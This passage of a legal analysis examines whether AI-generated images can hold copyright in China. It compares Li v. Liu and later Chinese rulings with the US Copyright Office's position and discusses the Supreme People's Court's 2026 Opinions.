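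5. **Editing and arrangement.** Li did not retouch the picture or combine it with other material. Authors Alliance, an American non-profit, concluded that the court had protected the output on the strength of prompting alone. Choosing one picture out of four does not count as authorship for the Office.

The US Copyright Office would almost certainly refuse to register the portrait. Davis Wright Tremaine expected the same result as in *Zarya of the Dawn*, but Li would get less protection than Kashtanova, who kept copyright in the text and the arrangement of the pages.

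The Beijing court and the US Copyright Office reach different results because they treat prompts differently. The court asked whether Li's choices were reflected in the portrait, and "some" intellectual investment was enough. The Office asks whether the user determined the visible expression. It accepts that prompting can be creative and that a sufficiently creative prompt may be copyrightable as text, but it denies that this creativity determines the picture. Danny Friedmann is therefore not quite right to argue that the two institutions share the same requirements and seem to differ only on whether prompting is creative. He also objects that neither has consistently demanded so much mental conception and control from traditional artists. That objection has more force against the Office, since its test is stricter.

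The Beijing court gave Li copyright in the whole portrait, including the details the model determined, whereas the US Copyright Office registers only the human contribution to a work. This has allowed the Office to register thousands of works made with AI.

That practice has led some lawyers to see the two countries as converging. Quinn Emanuel cites the American registration of an AI image called "A Single Piece of American Cheese" as evidence, though it acknowledges that the analysis still differs. But such registrations can be narrow. ArentFox Schiff's *Navigating the Intersection of AI and Copyright* describes one that covers only the "selection, coordination, and arrangement" of AI material, not the raw output. Authors Alliance overstates the difference between the countries when it describes a Chinese tendency to accept any human input and an emerging American consensus that AI-generated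 works are categorically uncopyrightable. The judges in *Li v. Liu* left room for weaker claims to fail, and some later Chinese courts have come closer to the American test.

### How Chinese rulings could affect people in the United States

One way someone with a Chinese copyright in an AI-generated image might try to use it against an American is to sue for infringement in an American court. Authors Alliance thinks this would probably fail. Under *Itar-Tass Russian News Agency v. Russian Kurier*, an influential 1998 appeal ruling, American courts apply foreign law to decide who owns a foreign work but American law to decide whether someone infringed it. Many courts have also applied American law to decide whether a foreign work is original and copyrightable. The Berne Convention, the main international copyright treaty, requires equal treatment for foreign works, not more protection than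 American works receive.

*TeamLab v. Museum of Dream Space* (2023) is an exception, in which a federal court in California applied Japanese law to decide whether the works in dispute had copyright, apparently because it thought American law would give the same answer. But American and Chinese law give different answers for Li's portrait. Authors Alliance predicts that even an American court applying Chinese law would probably deny protection, partly because so many Chinese scholars doubt that AI output contains enough human intelligence. That prediction seems too strong, because Chinese scholars are divided and *Li v. Liu*, though not binding on an American judge, is a Chinese court's reading of the statute that judge would apply.

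The second, more realistic risk is that a claimant wins in China and asks an American court to enforce the judgment. State law governs enforcement, and courts rarely refuse it merely because American law would have produced a different result. In *Sarl Louis Feraud International v. Viewfinder* (2007), a case about photographs of French dress designs, a federal appeals court indicated that the designs' lack of copyright in the United States would not by itself justify refusing to enforce the French judgment. But it treated fair use, the American doctrine that permits some unlicensed copying, as a matter of free speech and public policy. The trial court then refused enforcement on that ground. An American who had used an AI picture in commentary or parody could raise the same defence.

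The sums at stake have so far been too small to make enforcement worthwhile. The New York statute in *Viewfinder* concerns money judgments, so it would not apply to an order to apologise like the one Li won. Chinese courts deal only with infringement in China. Authors Alliance points out that Americans with no presence abroad therefore face little risk, while those who publish or sell abroad could be liable for copying a picture that anyone might be free to use in the United States.

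## Whether the ruling binds other Chinese courts, and which have followed it

*Li v. Liu* does not bind any other Chinese court. Judges in Beijing and Jiangsu province have since used much of its reasoning, but they have examined what the user did more closely. Two claims failed largely because the plaintiffs had kept no records. The Supreme People's Court did not settle whether the reasoning is correct in its September 2026 guidance.

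### The status of the judgment

Chinese law comes mainly from legislation, and a judgment binds only the parties to the case. Judges have a practical reason to follow the court that hears appeals from them, since it can overturn their rulings, but the Beijing Internet Court hears no appeals from other courts. The George Washington University translators give the case number as (2023) Jing 0491 Min Chu No. 11279, in which "Min Chu" means a civil case at first instance.

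The Supreme People's Court can give a lower court's ruling more weight by designating it a guiding case. Under rules from 2010, courts should refer to guiding cases when they decide similar disputes, though they still base the decision on the statute. Typical cases carry less weight. Courts at several levels publish them to educate the public and make rulings more consistent, but no judge has to follow them.

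The Beijing Internet Court put *Li v. Liu* first among the eight typical AI cases it published on 10 September 2025. National Law Review's *Early Jurisprudence from Beijing on the Intersection of Artificial Intelligence* (2025) pointed out that such cases may have limited authority unless the Supreme People's Court has also selected them. That court had selected two of the eight, both about personality rights, such as a person's right to their own voice, but not *Li v. Liu*.

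The Supreme People's Court's 2020 rules on searching for similar cases give *Li v. Liu* little weight outside Beijing. They generally direct judges to cases from the Supreme People's Court, their province's high court, the court directly above their own, and their own court. A judge of the Beijing Internet Court should therefore at least look at *Li v. Liu*, but a judge in Jiangsu can ignore it without giving a reason.

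National Law Review took the ruling to mean that whoever enters the prompts is the author of an AI-generated work. The Beijing court's own note on the case, translated in the same article, is more cautious. The court wrote that AI content is a work if it meets the legal definition, and that ownership can depend on the original intellectual contribution of each participant, including the developer, the user and the owner.

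### The later rulings

The table compares *Li v. Liu* with four later cases in which someone claimed copyright in material made with AI.

| Case | Tool | Human contribution | Evidence | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| *Li v. Liu*, Beijing, November 2023 | Stable Diffusion | Prompts, settings and three changes | Prompts, settings and a video reproducing the steps | Protected; 500 yuan |
| Half-heart picture, Changshu, October 2024 | Midjourney and Photoshop | Revised prompts and edits to the image | Prompt history, which the judges inspected | Protected; 10,000 yuan |
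| *Feng v. Dongshan*, Zhangjiagang, March 2025 | Midjourney | A short prompt; no proven revisions | No original records; failed attempt to regenerate the images | Not protected |
| Zhou's cat pendant, Beijing, announced September 2025 | AI image software | Not proven | A reconstruction made during the lawsuit | Claim failed |
| Short drama, Wuhan, reported September 2026 | AI tools, not named | A 47-episode series made with AI assistance | Not reported | Infringement; 20,000 yuan |

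The Changshu People's Court announced its ruling on 7 March 2025, but LexBlog dates the judgment to 18 October 2024. The disputed picture shows half a heart floating on the water in front of a city, and its reflection forms the other half. *Another Chinese court finds that AI-generated images can be protected by copyright* (Technology's Legal Edge, 2025) reports that the plaintiff had registered copyright in the picture. The defendants, a maker of inflatable models and a property company, had posted very similar images on social media.

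National Law Review's *Chinese Court Again Rules AI-Generated Images Are Eligible for Copyright Protection* (2025) explains that the judges first read Midjourney's user agreement, which gives users the rights in their output. Such a contract can settle whether Midjourney or its user owns any copyright in a picture, but not whether the picture qualifies as a work. The judges then logged into the platform in court to see how the plaintiff had revised the prompts. They held that these revisions and the Photoshop edits reflected a unique selection and arrangement.

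The property company had also built a three-dimensional installation based on the picture. The judges found that the installation did not infringe, because the plaintiff's copyright covered only the picture itself. Several defenders of *Li v. Liu* had predicted that rights in AI images would be narrow, and this finding supports their prediction.

Cao sees the Changshu ruling as continuing the approach in *Li v. Liu*. The Changshu plaintiff had a stronger case than Li, though, because the plaintiff had edited the image, while Li never retouched his portrait. National Law Review called the result the opposite of the U.S. Copyright Office's decision on *Zarya of the Dawn*, but the Office was also willing to protect a person's own edits to an AI image. Because the Changshu judges relied on both the prompts and the edits, their ruling does not show whether the prompts alone would have been enough.

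### The butterfly chairs

The Zhangjiagang People's Court, also in Jiangsu, issued what China Law Insight calls the first Chinese ruling to deny copyright to AI-generated pictures. In August 2023 a designer, Feng, posted images of butterfly-shaped chairs on Xiaohongshu, hoping to interest a manufacturer. She included her prompt, which asked for a children's chair with a jelly texture, in the shape of a cute pink butterfly, against a light background.

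One of the defendants approached Feng about making the chairs, but the talks failed. According to Technology's Legal Edge, the defendants then used her prompt to generate similar designs in Midjourney, revised them several times, and sold chairs based on the final version. Feng asked for 200,000 yuan and an end to the sales.

Accounts of the case disagree on the number of images and on whether anyone appealed. Asia Business Daily's *"AI Prompt-Generated Images Not Protected by Copyright"… First Ruling in China*, which relies on the Chinese newspaper Legal Daily, describes a series of 17 images and says neither side appealed. Technology's Legal Edge describes three images and an unsuccessful appeal to the Suzhou Intermediate People's Court. Both numbers could be right if Feng's series had 17 images and the lawsuit concerned three of them.

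There was probably an appeal. Zhang and Li (2026), in *AI-generated Content*, cite the case under a number with a two-digit court code, as used for intermediate courts. The Beijing Internet Court's code, 0491, has four digits. The appeal matters because Changshu and Zhangjiagang are both part of Suzhou, so their courts are under the same intermediate court. Judges in Changshu now have a practical reason to take the refusal seriously.

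The Zhangjiagang judges combined originality and intellectual achievement into one criterion, "original intellectual input". They reasoned that if a user merely enters a prompt for a picture on some theme, the AI plays the dominant role and the result should generally not count as a work. A user can meet the criterion by adding prompts, changing parameters, and selecting and polishing the results, provided these choices are personal and contribute substantially to expressive elements such as layout, proportion, perspective, colour or lines.

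Feng had not kept the original records. When she tried to regenerate the pictures for the court, the results differed considerably from the ones she had posted. Asia Business Daily also reports that the judges found the defendants' chair and promotional photographs markedly different from Feng's images, so she would probably have lost even if she had held copyright.

The judges also refused to protect Feng's prompt. The Huangpu court in Shanghai later refused to protect more elaborate prompts. China IP Law Update's *Shanghai Huangpu District People’s Court* (2026) describes six sets of them, for subjects such as jellyfish and gem trees in the style of the Art Nouveau artist Alphonse Mucha.

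### The cat pendant and the short drama

The most informative later ruling comes from the Beijing Internet Court itself. Zhou, a content creator, claimed to have generated a picture called "Cat Crystal Diamond Pendant" while working with a technology company, and to have posted it in a WeChat group chat. Zhou found the company using it in promotions in October 2023 and again in March 2024. The company replied that both sides had worked on the material and the prompts, and that Zhou could not prove how the picture was made.

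Zhou had no records from the original process and offered a reconstruction made during the lawsuit. China IP Law Update's *Beijing Internet Court Requires Evidence of Creative Effort to Claim Copyright Protection* explains why the judges rejected it. Zhou had used a software function that describes an existing picture, so the words came from the finished pendant and could not show what Zhou had originally typed. The court ruled for the company, and an appeal court upheld the decision.

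That appeal did not require a higher court to approve the reasoning in *Li v. Liu*, because a court can reject a claim by someone who cannot show what they contributed to the picture, whether or not it thinks AI pictures can ever be works.

The Jiang'an District People's Court in Wuhan heard a case about a much larger production. A company used AI to help make a 47-episode drama, about an hour long in total, and registered it with the national broadcasting regulator. One day after its release, another company's video channel copied the whole series, changed its title and added advertising. Neither side proved its losses or profits, so the judges set the damages themselves, taking into account the particular costs of making a drama with AI. Neither side appealed, according to the Hubei television programme 经视直播.

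The ruling shows that a Chinese court will protect an AI-assisted series from wholesale copying. It is weak evidence about prompting because a drama normally also involves a script, editing and the arrangement of scenes, and 经视直播 did not report how the judges dealt with originality or whether the defendant disputed it.

### What a user has to prove

The judges in *Li v. Liu* presumed that Li completed the picture independently. In Zhou's case the same court required the plaintiff to explain, with evidence, the creative thinking behind the picture, the prompts, and how the user had selected and modified the results. The two outcomes are consistent, because Li had explained his process and disclosed his inputs. But someone who read only the presumption in *Li v. Liu* would expect Zhou to have had less to prove.

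Judge Wang Yanjie, commenting on Zhou's case, said this was the ordinary rule that whoever makes a claim must prove it, which applies equally to traditional works. Wang added that generating a picture takes much less intellectual effort than painting one, so courts need to examine more closely whether the user contributed original thought. In practice the rule is stricter for AI users, because painters seldom have to explain how they made a painting. Wang suggested that users keep their prompts, sketches, and records of each round of selection and modification.

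Zhang Jinping (2025), in *构思决定论视野下生成式人工智能生成物的版权保护*, would protect AI-generated output only if the user has a record of the creative process and shows enough control for the original idea to be an effective cause of the final picture. Zhang argues that Chinese courts have borrowed their approach from photography, and that this moves the test of originality from the finished expression to the idea behind it. A camera mechanically fixes what the photographer has visualised, whereas a generative model converts the user's idea with some autonomy.

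The prompt history that the Changshu judges inspected is better evidence of a user's creative contribution than the ability to regenerate an image, because it shows what the user changed and in what order. Li could reproduce his portrait because he had the seed. Feng could not reproduce her images with Midjourney, and the judges took the differences as a sign that her images lacked expression of her own. But whether a program can produce the same image again depends largely on its design. Someone who revised an image for hours could be unable to reproduce it, even though someone with a saved seed and a one-line prompt could reproduce a picture after deciding almost nothing about it.

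### Whether the rulings conflict

Technology's Legal Edge argues that the Beijing, Changshu and Zhangjiagang courts applied the same principle to different facts. It says the Beijing and Changshu plaintiffs won because they refined their pictures, while Feng, the Zhangjiagang plaintiff, lost because she claimed the first output of a single prompt. Zhang and Li also see one standard but attribute the different outcomes to evidence, since the Beijing plaintiff had a video of his process and Feng had no records.

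The Zhangjiagang judges seem to have relied on both Feng's use of a single prompt and her missing records. But they remarked that merely entering a prompt should generally not produce a work, which suggests that better records alone would not have been enough for her to win. If the missing records had been her only problem, another designer could win by doing exactly what she did and saving everything.

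The Zhangjiagang court also required a substantial contribution to what the viewer sees, whereas the Beijing court had accepted "some" intellectual investment in 2023. Li did several of the things on the Zhangjiagang court's list and could prove it. He would have had more trouble showing a substantial contribution to the lines or colours, and would probably have had to rely on the framing.

The courts use similar concepts and reach compatible results, but the Zhangjiagang test is stricter. Technology's Legal Edge describes a possible convergence with the United States. Both the Zhangjiagang court and the U.S. Copyright Office do look at visible expression, but the Zhangjiagang judges would still let a user qualify by revising prompts and settings, which the Office did not accept for the systems it examined.

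### What the Supreme People's Court left open

The Supreme People's Court issued its *Opinions on Lawfully Trying Cases Involving Artificial Intelligence Disputes* (the 2026 Opinions) on 7 September 2026. The document has 24 articles on matters from face-swapping to self-driving cars, including five on intellectual property. It guides judges, but they cannot cite it as a legal basis for a ruling, as they could a formal judicial interpretation. In its announcement, the court said it had left out questions on which consensus was hard to reach and would address them when it had more experience.

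The only article on AI-generated content, Article 12, concerns content that infringes someone else's copyright. According to 人民法院报, judges should consider the type of AI service, the industry, the source of the training data, and each party's involvement, preventive measures and earnings. They should then divide responsibility among the developer, the provider and the user.

Judge Li Jian, who heads the Supreme People's Court's intellectual property division, explained the article at the press conference. Beijing Youth Daily's *最高法发布重要《意见》* (2026) reported these main points:

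- Nobody escapes liability merely because an AI generated the infringing content. Responsibility should match each party's control and duty of care.
- A copyright owner who sues a developer or provider has to produce initial evidence that the AI generated the content and that it is substantially similar to the owner's work.
- A developer who denies infringement has to produce evidence about the training data, the training process and how the model operates.
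- A user infringes by generating something substantially similar to an earlier work that the user knew or should have known about, unless an exception such as fair use applies.

None of this settles whether a picture like Li's is a work. A plaintiff in Li's position would have to establish that it is one before Article 12 could help against someone who used AI to imitate the picture.

Li Jian said that the omission was deliberate. He said opinions had differed widely during drafting on whether AI-generated content can have copyright and on how the law should treat the unlicensed use of works to train models, and that both questions needed to be better understood. He told reporters that the court would keep learning from cases and try to build a consensus, according to China Youth Daily.

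The drafters gave more detail in a commentary published the same day, which Yicai's *最高法明确涉AI知产纠纷案件审理规则* (2026) summarised. They noted that users fairly often claim copyright in AI output and that courts have taken different views. They wrote that a work must be created by a human being, be original and have a certain form of expression. They added that scholars and judges still disagree sharply about whether AI output can meet these requirements, and that no country has yet laid down a rule on the question.

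The last reason is overstated, because the United Kingdom legislated for computer-generated works without a human author in 1988, although not with today's image generators in mind. The first requirement on the drafters' list, that a human being created the work, is closer to the older test in *Feilin* than to the one in *Li v. Liu*. But the drafters did not apply their list to any picture, so it would be wrong to read it as a rejection of *Li v. Liu*.

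The Supreme People's Court was more decisive about patents. Under the 2026 Opinions, a person who uses AI to make an invention is its inventor if they contributed creatively to its substantive features. Since the court was willing to set a test of human contribution there, its silence on copyright seems to reflect disagreement rather than reluctance to address AI and creativity at all.

Two days later the Supreme People's Court's website carried a 人民法院报 profile of the Beijing Internet Court that called *Li v. Liu* a "benchmark judgment" in AI governance. As signs of the ruling's influence, the profile listed its translation and discussion by Japanese and German scholars and its citation by the U.S. Copyright Office, but omitted that the Office takes the opposite view of prompting. The profile appeared among news from local courts and celebrated the Beijing court's work in its eighth year.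 It suggests that the ruling does not embarrass the Supreme People's Court, but such publicity does not change a judgment's legal status.

Government policy offers somewhat better evidence of how the law may develop. The Supreme People's Court's announcement quoted China's new five-year plan, which calls for exploring rules on who owns AI-generated output and on the rights and responsibilities of developers, operators and users. A separate State Council plan calls for better rules to protect such output as intellectual property. Rules on ownership make sense only if there is something to own, so these plans favour some kind of protection. But they do not specify copyright, and lawmakers could create a separate, weaker right.

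In *规则转译*, Sun Haoliang (2026) expects the courts to gather experience through guidance to judges and the People's Court Case Database, a national collection of reference cases, before adopting a uniform rule. Sun is a vice-president of Northwest University of Political Science and Law. The 2026 Opinions also allow higher courts to take over cases from lower ones, so a future dispute over an AI-generated image could begin in a court with more authority than the one that decided *Li v. Liu*.
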